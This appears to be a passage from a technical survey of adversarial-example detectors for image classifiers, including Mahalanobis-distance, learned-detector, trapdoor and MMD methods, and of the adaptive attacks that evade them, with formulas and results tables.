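The inverse covariance matrix divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25 within each class. A shift of 2 away from the class mean gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of $2^2/4 = 1$ along the first axis and $2^2/0.25 = 16$ along the second, though the Euclidean distance is the same. An attacker who wants to stay undetected therefore moves the features along the first axis, where the variance is larger.

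The same example can have two classes, with means at (0, 0) and (8, 0), and a classifier that chooses the class with the nearer mean. The label then changes where the first feature passes 4. An attack moves an image from the first class to (5, 1), so the classifier assigns it to the second. Its squared distance from the second class is $9/4 + 1/0.25 = 6.25$, so a detector with a threshold of 6 rejects it. Nearly two thirds of that score comes from the second feature, which has no effect on the label. The gradient of the score with respect to the features is (−1.5, 8), so an attacker who uses gradient descent to lower the score mostly reduces the second feature. Halving that feature lowers the score to 3.25, and the detector accepts the image even though it is still misclassified.

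Real attackers control pixels, not features, so a change that corrects one feature may disturb others. But the example shows the value of checking whether, in a real network, the directions that raise the detector's score are the same ones that determine the label.

### The Gaussian assumption

Lee and colleagues justify the score by a link between Gaussian distributions and the softmax. Suppose the features of each class $c$ follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $\Sigma$. The log-odds between classes $a$ and $b$ are then

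$$\ln\frac{P(a\mid f)}{P(b\mid f)} = (\mu_a-\mu_b)^\top \Sigma^{-1} f + \text{constant}.$$

If each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share the covariance $\Sigma$, the quadratic term $f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$ cancels in the log-odds between two classes, which leaves a linear function of the features $f$. A softmax layer also computes log-odds that are linear in the features, so Lee and colleagues infer that a trained network's features might follow such Gaussians.

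The inference is weak, because many other distributions give the same log-odds. Multiplying every class's density by the same function of $f$ changes the feature distribution but leaves the log-odds unchanged up to a constant. The team checked the idea by labelling test images according to the nearest class mean. This gave 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, against 93.6% for the softmax, and 74.0% against 77.6% on CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet. So the class means capture most of what the network has learned about labels. But a detector depends on how features behave far from the means, which this check doesn't measure.

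### From distances to a verdict

The full detector computes a distance at several depths of the network and adjusts the image before each measurement. For a new image, at the end of every block of layers, it does the following:

1. Average each channel of the activations over all positions in the image, which leaves one number per channel.
2. Find the class whose mean is nearest at that layer.
3. Nudge the image towards that class and measure the distance again.
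4. Pass the distances from all layers to a logistic regression, which weights them and outputs the final score.

The nudge in step 3, which Lee and colleagues call input pre-processing, is

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x A(x)\big).$$

The detector first changes every input, clean or adversarial, with a single gradient-sign step that makes it look less suspicious. This improves detection only if it separates the two groups further, for example by lowering the scores of clean images more. Lee and colleagues tested the step on out-of-distribution images, meaning images of a kind the network was not trained on, by using the detector to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from street-view house numbers. With the final layer alone, the AUROC was 93.9%. Adding the step raised it to 98.3%, using all the layers without the step raised it to 98.4%, and combining the two raised it to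 99.1%.

Averaging each channel's activations in step 1 makes the computation manageable but discards information. An attacker can arrange the activations within a channel freely as long as their average stays ordinary. The logistic regression then receives only a handful of distances as input.

### The original detection figures

The table gives AUROC figures for a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The first three rows show results for detectors trained and tested on the same attack. The last row shows results for detectors trained only on the fast gradient sign method.

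| Detector | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density plus softmax confidence | 81.2% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 55.9% |
| LID | 99.7% | 96.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.9% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% |
| Mahalanobis, trained on fast gradient sign | 99.9% | 98.9% | 78.1% | 93.9% |

The Mahalanobis detector performed best in most of the team's comparisons across three data sets and two networks. It also detected attacks it had not been trained on fairly well, with DeepFool as the main exception. On the Street View House Numbers data set, training on the fast gradient sign method instead of DeepFool reduced the AUROC against DeepFool from 95.7% to 72.2%.

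The paper's introduction gives 95.8% as the share of Carlini–Wagner examples caught when the detector accepts 95% of clean images, but the results table gives the same number as an AUROC. A detector with that AUROC could catch far fewer than 95.8% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. The LID figure of 82.2% is also well below the 98.9% that Ma and colleagues reported for the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10, so the results depend heavily on the choice of network and attack settings.

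The perturbations were also large. The mean L-infinity distortion on this network was 0.25 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.36 for DeepFool. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, these distortions are roughly eight to twelve times the usual limit of 0.031. All the attacks were oblivious, meaning they were not designed to evade the detector.

Later figures for the same detector were lower. In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023) rebuilt it on a 110-layer ResNet and replaced the logistic regression with a random forest. Its AUROC against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 was 88%.

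### The signal lies where the classifier isn't looking

Lee and colleagues presented their score as an outgrowth of classification, since the same distances can assign labels. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, concluded that the detection signal comes from something other than classification. They were puzzled that the score worked at all, because one shared covariance matrix describes the features badly. A softmax layer compares features mainly by their angle, so each class stretches out from the origin in its own direction.

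They rewrote the distance along the principal components of the features, which are uncorrelated directions ordered from the widest spread to the narrowest. If $y_i$ is the deviation from the mean along direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance there, the squared distance is

$$\sum_{i} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Their experiment extended the two-axis example to the 512 directions in the final layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet. The nine directions with the most variance accounted for about 70% of the total. They then measured how well different groups of directions classified CIFAR-10 images and how well each group distinguished those images from images of house numbers.

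| Directions used | Classification accuracy | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| Widest 9 | 94.1% | 88.1% |
| Other 503 | 20.5% | 94.1% |

The classifier needs only the nine widest directions. The other 503 are almost useless for classification (guessing would give 10% accuracy), but they work as well as the full set for detecting unfamiliar images. The two columns use slightly different directions, because Kamoi and Kobayashi computed those for accuracy from the raw features and those for detection after subtracting the nearest class mean. They call the choice of nine arbitrary, but it is a natural choice for ten classes, whose means can differ along at most nine directions.

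A second experiment, which discarded the class labels and measured every input's distance from a single overall mean, supports the same reading. With the ResNet on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against the Carlini–Wagner attack fell only from 95.9% to 95.8%. Class information does sometimes matter, since discarding it on CIFAR-100 lowered the AUROC against DeepFool from 85.3% to 73.5%.

An oblivious attack disturbs the narrow directions by accident, because its loss doesn't constrain them, and this contributes little or nothing to the misclassification. An adaptive attacker can optimize for features that stay typical along the narrow directions while moving into another class along the wide ones. These two aims should conflict less than they would if the detector and the classifier relied on the same directions. This is an inference from how the features behave, and it doesn't establish that a small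 change to the pixels can control about 500 directions at once.

### The garbage-image test

Lee and colleagues tested their detector in a white-box setting in an appendix to the 2018 paper. They chose a target class $c$ and searched for an image $x_g$ that minimizes the distance to that class's mean:

$$\text{minimize}\quad \big(f(x_g)-\mu_c\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x_g)-\mu_c\big).$$

One version of the attack used only the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet, and another used the end of every block. The resulting images looked like random noise, and the classifier gave them the target label. The detector separated them from real test images better than the older detectors, and the team concluded that the detector is robust to such attacks.

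This objective does not refer to a photograph, so the garbage images had to acquire ordinary features at every depth without a natural picture to start from. An attacker who wants to pass off a picture of a cat as a dog starts with natural edges, colours and textures, so the image's early-layer features are already close to ordinary. The attacker has to move the later features to another class without spoiling the early ones. Making garbage images is harder in this respect, but easier in another because there was no distortion limit. Given these differences, the result is weak evidence about disguised photographs.

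The missing limit also makes the failure suspicious, as it did in the white-box test of LID, because acceptable images existed and the search didn't find them.

Another gap is that the attack minimizes the raw distance, while the detector slightly perturbs each image to lower the distance before measuring it. Lee and colleagues note that this perturbation was very useful for catching garbage images. This is probably because the attack had already pushed the distance close to a local minimum, so one more step could hardly lower it, whereas the distance for a clean photograph could still fall. An attacker could try to correct for this by including the perturbation in the objective.

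Lee and colleagues also argue that an attacker would struggle to learn the class means and covariance, because computing them requires information about the training data. But other data should work almost as well, as they did against the kernel density detector. An experiment from 2026, described below, supports this.

### Small changes that hide unfamiliar images

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked the Mahalanobis score directly, under a very tight distortion limit. The network was a large vision transformer pretrained on a huge image collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The detector had to recognise CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution, which is hard because the two data sets differ only in what their images show. Without an attack, the detector had an AUROC of 98.0%, compared with about 96% for people.

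Fort ran 30 gradient-sign steps on each of 128 CIFAR-10 images to lower the detector's score. One airplane image started at about 2,800, a score typical of out-of-distribution images, and ended at about 600. CIFAR-100 images cluster around 1,000, so the altered airplane scored as more typical than most of the detector's training images. The table shows how the attack affects AUROC when no pixel value changes by more than 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level scale.

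| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |

A value below 50% means that the detector usually rates the attacked out-of-distribution inputs as more typical than the in-distribution ones. An attacker could also make the system reject legitimate inputs, since Fort used the same attack to raise the score of a CIFAR-100 picture of a crab from about 1,000 to about 2,800.

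The relative distance in the last row subtracts the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the training data, regardless of class:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(x) = \mathrm{MD}_c(x) - \mathrm{MD}_0(x).$$

In the two-class example, with classes of equal size, the overall Gaussian has mean (4, 0) and variances of 20 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The image at (5, 1) has a distance of 6.25 from the second class and $1/20 + 4 = 4.05$ from the overall mean, so its relative distance is $6.25 - 4.05 = 2.2$. The second axis contributes 4 to both distances, so its contribution cancels.

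Subtraction therefore removes directions in which the classes don't differ, so an attacker gains nothing by making an image's features look typical along them. This may partly explain why the relative distance resisted attack better. But Kamoi and Kobayashi traced much of the ordinary score's detecting power to these directions, so the relative distance could miss adversarial images that the ordinary one would catch. Fort's figures can't be used to check this, because they concern unfamiliar objects. They are also an upper limit on robustness, since the attack was short and Fort chose its step size arbitrarily.

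Fort's attacker has an easier task than this report's definition of success requires, because the attack only has to lower the anomaly score within a distortion limit and the label doesn't matter. The experiment still shows that a change far too small to see can move this score across its whole range, even on a large modern network.

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) covers a wider group of detectors, all of which work on an already trained classifier. It defines robustness as recognising out-of-distribution images even after an attacker has perturbed them, and criticises standard comparisons of these detectors for neglecting that ability. It also warns that such detectors struggle to identify PGD examples as outliers. This is a separate weakness, because the attacker starts with a familiar image and changes the label the classifier assigns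 to it, rather than disguising an unfamiliar image as a familiar one.

### Penalizing the distance

The medical-image attack of Yao and colleagues, which weakened LID detectors, does aim for a wrong label and a low score within a distortion limit. Its penalty, which raises the likelihood of each layer's features under a Gaussian, is very close to a Mahalanobis distance. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$,

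$$\ln \mathcal{N}(f;\mu,\Sigma) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(f-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu) + \text{constant},$$

so raising the likelihood is the same as reducing the squared distance to $\mu$. The main difference from the detector of Lee and colleagues is that the attack uses several Gaussians for each class.

Yao and colleagues report that their method bypassed a range of detectors more efficiently than competing adaptive attacks. Their longer 2023 version extends the tests from two-dimensional images to three-dimensional scans. This work is the closest match to the relevant threat, though its results on medical images may not apply to ordinary photographs.

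The most complete sweep of a distance penalty comes from 2026 and reverses the usual threat. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Ali Borji altered CIFAR-10 images so heavily that people could no longer recognise them, while the classifier kept giving the original, correct label. The attack minimizes

$$L(x', y) + \lambda A(x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_2 \ge \varepsilon,$$

where $L$ is the loss on the true label $y$. The distortion limit is a minimum instead of a maximum. Whenever a step brings the image too close to the original, the attack pushes it back out. In a small pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85% on clean images to 9% at an L2 distortion of 12, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 100%.

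A Mahalanobis detector on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 caught all of these images when they were made without a penalty. Its threshold was set for a 5% false-positive rate on clean images held out from the fitting. Two detectors that use only the classifier's outputs caught none. Borji then varied the penalty's weight while keeping the distortion at about 12.

| Weight λ | Original label kept | Detected | Detected by a detector fitted to other data |
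|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 0% |

With the smallest penalty weight in the sweep, the detector caught none of the adversarial inputs, and the attack caused just as many misclassifications with no more distortion. Weights up to twenty times larger worked almost as well, so the attack needed little tuning. The last column gives results for an attacker with limited knowledge. Borji fitted a second detector to a separate set of images, did not use it in the attack, and found that it failed in the same way. This is evidence against the claim that keeping the means and covariance secret offers much protection.

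The attack also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, where a penalty weight of 0.001 again reduced detection from 100% to zero. On a small vision transformer, the detector caught 43% of the images without the penalty and none with it. A detector on an earlier layer still flagged 22% of the images when the attack penalized only the last hidden layer, but neither detector flagged any when it penalized both layers.

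The inverted threat makes the attacker's task much easier. A clean image already has the right label and usually a low score. The attacker has to preserve both while changing the image, and can alter thousands of pixel values with no limit on distortion. In the usual threat, the attacker has to move the features from one class to another while barely changing the pixels. The sweep therefore shows that a great many strange images have ordinary features and that a simple gradient penalty finds them, but not how much distortion it takes to disguise a wrong label.

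In the same paper, the detector flagged 98% of ordinary PGD examples, which were not designed to evade it, and 70% of house-number images.

### An attack that mostly failed

One adaptive test seems to favour the Mahalanobis detector. It comes from Karkar and colleagues, who wanted to compare that detector with their own under attack. Their detector treats a residual network as a system that moves each input a little at every block. It records the length and direction of each movement and passes them to a random forest. The researchers also trained some networks with a penalty on the total movement, called transport regularization, hoping that clean inputs would follow more regular paths and abnormal ones would stand out.

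For the comparison, they used a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the classifier alone and collected 1,700 images that fooled it but were caught by the detector. Starting from each of these images, they ran a second attack, HopSkipJump, against the classifier and detector together. They treated "detected" as an additional class, much as Carlini and Wagner had, and aimed for the same wrong label as before. The table shows the share of these images that the second attack altered to evade the detector.

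| Detector | Ordinary network | Regularized network |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.7% | 12.9% |
| Karkar and colleagues' own | 16.5% | 6.8% |

The Mahalanobis detector resisted three quarters of the attacks, but these percentages cover only images that it had initially caught. In a separate table, it caught 83.5% of successful Carlini–Wagner examples on the ordinary network, so 16.5% passed without any attempt to evade it. If the second attack gets 25.7% of the rest past the detector, about 38% get through in total. On the regularized network, the same calculation gives about 18%. Both totals are rough because the detection rates come from a stronger version of the detector, which combines several random forests and which Karkar and colleagues did not attack.

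At the 83.5% detection rate, the detector also rejected 12.4% of clean images. A defender who could tolerate only the usual 5% false-positive rate would have to raise the threshold and would catch fewer attacks.

The second attack, HopSkipJump, may have failed so often because it uses no gradients. It submits images and receives only the label or the word "detected", and Karkar and colleagues allowed it 50 rounds and 10,000 evaluations. It had to find by trial and error what an attacker with the class means could compute directly. The team chose this method because their version of the detector ends in a random forest, which has no gradient. The original detector ends in a logistic regression, which has one. Even with a random forest, the distances that feed it are differentiable. An attacker could lower them at every layer, or match them to those of a clean image, and then check whether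 the forest accepts the result.

Karkar and colleagues tried a similar attack on their own detector. They searched for a set of detector inputs that the detector's random forest would accept, then used gradient-based optimization to alter the image until it produced values close to those inputs. On the regularized network, this raised the conversion rate from 6.8% to 14%. They report no such figure for the Mahalanobis detector. They acknowledge that a method built for random forests or a better classification loss could strengthen the attack further.

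The blind search's low success rate probably reflects mostly the weakness of the attack. Fort and Borji each changed the same kind of score at will by following its gradient, and in another experiment an attack bypassed a simpler Mahalanobis detector, with a diagonal covariance matrix, every time on CIFAR-10. A weak attack is a less convincing explanation for the regularized network, where the blind search succeeded only half as often. Regularization may have made evasion harder by drawing clean features closer together and leaving a smaller region for the attacker to hit, or it may only have changed how easily a blind search finds that region. A gradient attack on both networks, with the same distortion limit, would distinguish the two explanations, but Karkar and colleagues did not run one on this detector.

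## Detectors built on activation statistics

Kernel density, LID and Mahalanobis scores all compare an input's features with those of clean training images. Other detectors instead train a second network to recognise the activations that attacks produce, reduce the activations to a few statistics, or look for a pattern that the defender planted in the network. These detectors did well against simple attacks, but on CIFAR-10 attackers evaded them with changes too small to see.

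### A second network on a hidden layer

In 2017, Metzen and colleagues froze the weights of a 32-layer ResNet that classified 91.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and attached a small convolutional network to one of its hidden layers. They then made an adversarial version of every training image and trained the small network to output the probability that an input is adversarial, which serves as the anomaly score.

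Metzen and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, so guessing would give 50%. The detector was over 80% accurate against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and over 90% accurate against those that cut it below 10%. A detector trained on small distortions also recognised larger ones from the same attack, but the reverse did not hold. They concluded that, of the many possible perturbations, these attacks produce ones with regular patterns that the detector can learn. An attacker who knows about the detector can select different perturbations.

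They tried this themselves with the update

$$x^{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big(x^n + \alpha\,[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{cls}}) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{det}})]\big),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss on the true label and $L_{\mathrm{det}}$ is the detector's loss on the verdict "adversarial". The attack tries to raise both. It takes the signs before adding them, so a difference in the lengths of the two gradients does no harm. With $\sigma = 0.3$, a pixel value moves by $\alpha$ where the signs agree. Where they disagree, it moves by $0.7\alpha - 0.3\alpha = 0.4\alpha$ in the direction that hurts the classifier. The detector's gradient therefore never reverses a step against the classifier and only slows some pixels down.

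This defeated the detector. With a distortion limit of one step on the 256-level scale and $\sigma$ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector's accuracy fell close to 50% and the classifier's fell below 30%. The detector's figure counts only adversarial images that fooled the classifier. Training the detector on such attacks kept its accuracy above 70%. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* later framed this approach as a game between attacker and defender.

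Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector later in 2017 and confirmed that it caught 99% of adversarial images from two simple attacks, the fast gradient sign method and the saliency-map attack. Against their own L2 attack, which was not designed to evade the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones. With that many false alarms, the detector was of little use even when no one was trying to evade it.

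Some of the shortfall may come from poor training. Carlini and Wagner found the detector very sensitive to its settings and starting weights. Metzen and colleagues had a similar problem on ten classes of ImageNet, where a detector trained on one L2 attack at a small distortion did no better than chance. A detector trained on the same attack at three times that distortion was 78% accurate at the smaller distortion, so the smaller distortion did leave a detectable pattern.

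In the white-box setting, Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and the detector together as one classifier with an extra class, and evaded the detector completely. The mean L2 distortion rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227. A distortion of 0.227 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 1/255 of its range.

Keeping the detector's weights secret helped little. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a detector on each half and attacked one detector with full knowledge of the classifier. Of the low-confidence examples, 84% also worked against the other detector. Of the high-confidence examples, 98% did, and they needed 28% more distortion, which was still invisible. The paper labels these as MNIST results, probably by mistake, since Metzen and colleagues had proposed the detector for larger images and Carlini and Wagner discuss it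 only for CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner studied ten detection schemes and judged those that relied on a second neural network the least effective. The detector network is vulnerable to adversarial inputs, like the classifier it protects, and an attacker can use its gradient just as easily.

### Statistics of the convolutional layers

A detector could avoid this problem by using simple fixed statistics and a simple classifier. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, began with the principal components of features from a late layer of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. Adversarial images were mixed in with clean ones along the two components with the most variance, but some lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean along those with the least.

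A classifier built on the narrow directions separated clean from adversarial inputs with more than 99% accuracy, but Li and Li abandoned it because these directions contribute almost nothing to the label. An attacker who knew about the detector could therefore remove the traces without weakening the attack. The Mahalanobis detector, published two years later, gets much of its signal from such directions.

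Instead, Li and Li looked for statistics that a single image could supply. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of positions with $K$ numbers at each, so one image yields a whole sample of $K$-dimensional points. For each of the $K$ channels they recorded the minimum, the maximum and the three quartiles. They also recorded how strongly the image uses each principal component $j$,

$$s_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} |z_{pj}|,$$

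where $z_{pj}$ is the standardised coordinate of position $p$ along component $j$ and $n$ is the number of positions.

These statistics feed a cascade with one support vector machine per layer. The detector accepts any image that a stage classifies as normal and passes the rest to the next stage. The cascade's false-positive and true-positive rates are therefore each the product of the corresponding rates at the individual stages. If each of five stages passes on 97% of the adversarial images that reach it, the cascade catches $0.97^5$, or about 86%, of all adversarial images.

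The original tests used an early optimization attack that ignored the detector. The cascade had an AUROC of 90.7% on the ImageNet classifier AlexNet and an accuracy of 90.7% on VGG-16. Using only the first VGG layer, it identified more than 80% of the normal images without mistaking any adversarial image for normal.

Li and Li also made the doubtful claim that their statistics have no usable gradient, which would block gradient attacks. Max-pooling layers also take a maximum, and networks with such layers train by gradient descent without difficulty. A quartile can likewise pass its gradient to whichever position holds that rank.

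Carlini and Wagner did not need to test the claim, because their standard L2 attack defeated the detector without being adapted to it, and so needed no extra distortion. Even after training on examples from that attack, the first stage caught only 62% of them on MNIST, at a 37% false-positive rate, and 56% on CIFAR-10, at a 40% false-positive rate.

Carlini and Wagner also report that the full cascade wrongly flagged 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. These figures probably don't describe Li and Li's design, because Carlini and Wagner describe a cascade that rejects an image if any stage rejects it, which makes false positives accumulate. If two independent stages each flag 40% of clean images, this rule gives a false-positive rate of 64%, while Li and Li's rule, which requires both stages to flag an image, gives 16%. But Li and Li's rule would also reduce detection from 56%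 to 31%, so the detector would still perform poorly.

The first-stage figures do not depend on the rule, and they are only modestly better than chance. However, they come from small images. The detector might do better on ImageNet, where images produce larger grids and so give more positions from which to estimate each statistic. Carlini and Wagner argued that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack, but they did not run this detector on ImageNet.

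### Dense-Layer-Analysis and trapdoors

Researchers later returned to learned detectors and made stronger claims for them. Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) proposed Dense-Layer-Analysis in *DLA*. The method joins the activations of all of a network's dense layers, those in which every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer, into one vector. It then gives this vector to an "alarm" network with six dense layers of its own. The team trained a separate alarm network for each of five attacks and another for all five together. They expected adversarial inputs to leave a characteristic pattern whatever the attack.

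Unlike many earlier designers, Sperl and colleagues tested their method with a white-box attack that used Carlini and Wagner's combined loss. They concluded that the method could not easily be bypassed. Bryniarski and colleagues report that attacks in the original evaluation succeeded at most 13% of the time at an L-infinity limit of 0.01.

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), Shan, Wenger and colleagues set a trap to make attacks leave a known trace, instead of looking for traces that attacks happen to leave. During training, the defender adds a small pattern to some images and teaches the network to give them a particular label. This creates a shortcut to the label, called a trapdoor. A gradient attack is likely to find the trapdoor because following it lowers the loss quickly. For CIFAR-10, the pattern for each label consisted of five sets of randomly chosen 3-by-3 squares.

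The defender records a signature $S$, the average feature vector of images that carry the pattern. The anomaly score is the cosine similarity between an input's features and the signature:

$$A(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot S}{\|f(x)\|_2\,\|S\|_2}.$$

If the signature is (3, 4), an input with features (4, 3) scores 24/25 = 0.96, and one with features (4, −3) scores 0. The score depends only on the direction of the feature vector, so doubling the features doesn't change it. As an extra precaution, the detector ignores a random selection of features when comparing.

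The trap worked against an attacker who didn't know about it. When Bryniarski and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method on a protected CIFAR-10 network, the classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 6%, but the detector had an AUROC of 99.4%.

They then used their selective and orthogonal versions of PGD. Against Dense-Layer-Analysis, the attacker lowered the alarm network's loss. Against trapdoors, the attacker had to reach the target label while keeping the features from pointing along the signature. The table also includes a detector by Tian and colleagues, which compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second classifier run on a wavelet transform of the image. Each figure is the share of attacks that reached a randomly chosen wrong label and passed the detector.

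| Detector | Attack | Limit 0.01, 5% false positives | Limit 0.01, 50% false positives | Limit 0.031, 5% false positives | Limit 0.031, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | Orthogonal | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Trapdoors | Selective | 99.8% | 50.5% | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Dense-Layer-Analysis | Orthogonal | 37.4% | 16.3% | 100% | 71.8% |
| Dense-Layer-Analysis | Selective | 83% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |
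| Tian and colleagues | Orthogonal | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Tian and colleagues | Selective | 91.1% | 49.1% | 100% | 88.6% |

No defender could use a detector that rejects half of all clean images, but the columns for a 50% false-positive rate show how normal the adversarial images' detector scores were. Against trapdoors, at least 92% of the orthogonal attack's images fooled the classifier and scored as less suspicious than the median clean image.

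The original paper on trapdoors had reported an attack success rate of 2%. A trapdoor is a planted shortcut that attracts an attack looking for the easiest route to a label, but other routes remain, and an attack that penalizes the trapdoor's signature takes one of them. Shan and colleagues had partly anticipated this. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* reports that they worked with an outside collaborator before publication to design attacks on the trapdoors, and that these attacks weakened the defense.

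Dense-Layer-Analysis resisted attack best at the tighter limit, which allows each pixel value to change by about 2.5 steps out of 255. It is the only one of the three against which the orthogonal attack did much worse than the selective one. Bryniarski and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the alarm network depends on the same activations that decide the label, so the two gradients conflict more and the projection removes most of each step. The protection disappeared at the usual limit of 0.031.

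Bryniarski and colleagues sent their adversarial images to the designers of trapdoors and of Dense-Layer-Analysis, who confirmed the results. Their confirmation matters especially for trapdoors, because the attackers had converted the network to different software and could have accidentally broken the detector in the process.

### Logits under noise and attribute neurons

"The Odds are Odd" is the noise-based detector by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann that Tramèr and colleagues broke by logit matching. For the predicted class $y$ and each rival class $z$, it computes the average shift in the gap between their logits:

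$$g_{y,z}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\,(Z_z(x+\eta)-Z_y(x+\eta)) - (Z_z(x)-Z_y(x))\,\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the noise. Suppose the predicted class leads a rival by 9 to 4, and noise changes the average logits to 6 and 5. The gap moves from −5 to −1, a shift of 4. The larger the shift, the more suspicious the input. The rival that gains most is often the true class, since noise tends to undo the attack.

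The attacker controls both parts of this formula, the logits with noise and the logits without it. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran evaded the detector in 2019 with adversarial images whose logits resemble those of clean images. The 2020 attack by Tramèr and colleagues evaded detection completely only once it averaged over noise at each step. The averaging probably helped so much because it makes the logits with noise resemble those of clean images too, and the detector uses only these two sets of logits.

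AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability"), a 2018 detector for face recognition, also compares two sets of outputs. One comes from the original network and the other from a copy that strengthens neurons identified as responding to facial attributes, such as the eyes or nose, and weakens the rest. The detector rejects a face if the two networks disagree about whose it is. In 2019 Carlini found that untargeted attacks on the original network alone already evaded the detector, so an attacker did not need a joint objective or any extra distortion.

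### One attack for many detectors

Most of these breaks required someone to study one detector and design an objective for it. Kaya and colleagues wanted an attack that would work without this customisation. If their distribution-matching attack, introduced earlier, succeeds fully at every layer, no feature statistic can distinguish adversarial images from clean ones.

The attack's penalty is based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a set of adversarial feature vectors $a$ and a set of clean ones $b$, its square is

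$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(a,a')} + \overline{k(b,b')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,b)}, \qquad k(u,v)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|u-v\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The bars denote averages over pairs, and $k$ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set but 0.2 between them, the squared MMD is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. If the attack raises the average similarity between the sets to 0.58, the squared MMD falls to 0.04. Every term has a gradient, so the attacker can minimize the squared MMD with PGD.

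Detectors can also use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to judge a set of images as a whole. They flag the set if its measured MMD from a clean set is larger than chance alone would likely produce between two clean sets. Such detectors use more evidence than those that examine one image at a time, but they assume that a set contains either only adversarial images or only clean ones, which limits their practical use.

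The test is weak on raw pixels. Carlini and Wagner found that it missed their standard attack with 100 images on MNIST, and even with 10,000 on CIFAR-10. It is much stronger on hidden features. SAMMD, a 2021 detector by Gao and colleagues that uses the last hidden layer, flagged every set of just 30 PGD examples. Gao and colleagues also claimed that it withstood an adaptive attack.

The table shows results for the attack by Kaya and colleagues with an L-infinity limit of 0.03. The last two columns give the share of 300-image sets that the detectors flagged. "Best layer" is an MMD test on the single layer where it detected the attack most often. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

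| Data and network | Images that fooled the classifier | Flagged, best layer | Flagged by SAMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 97% | 7% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 94% | 4% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 100% | 9% | 1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 100% | 6% | 2% |

Most of these rates are close to the false-alarm rate of about 5%. Switching to another statistic did not help the defender. A test that trains a classifier to separate the two sets flagged at most 6% of them on the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

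The match isn't perfect, however. SAMMD flagged 28% of the sets on VGG-16. On the ResNet it flagged 78%, with a false-alarm rate of 4%, once it had 1,000 adversarial images for tuning and another 1,000 to test. A defender who collected thousands of examples of one attack could therefore detect it, but the attacker would already have fooled the classifier thousands of times.

In Carlini and Wagner's experiment, hiding the network protected the defender more than hiding the detector did. When Kaya and colleagues made adversarial images on one ResNet-50 and used them against another, only 46% fooled the second network. The best single-layer test flagged 84% of sets of 100, compared with 3% when the attacker knew the network. Adversarial training also made the attack harder. At the same distortion limit, only 42% of images fooled the adversarially trained network, and SAMMD flagged 37% of the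 sets of 300. Ordinary PGD did worse in both experiments because the detectors flagged every set it produced.

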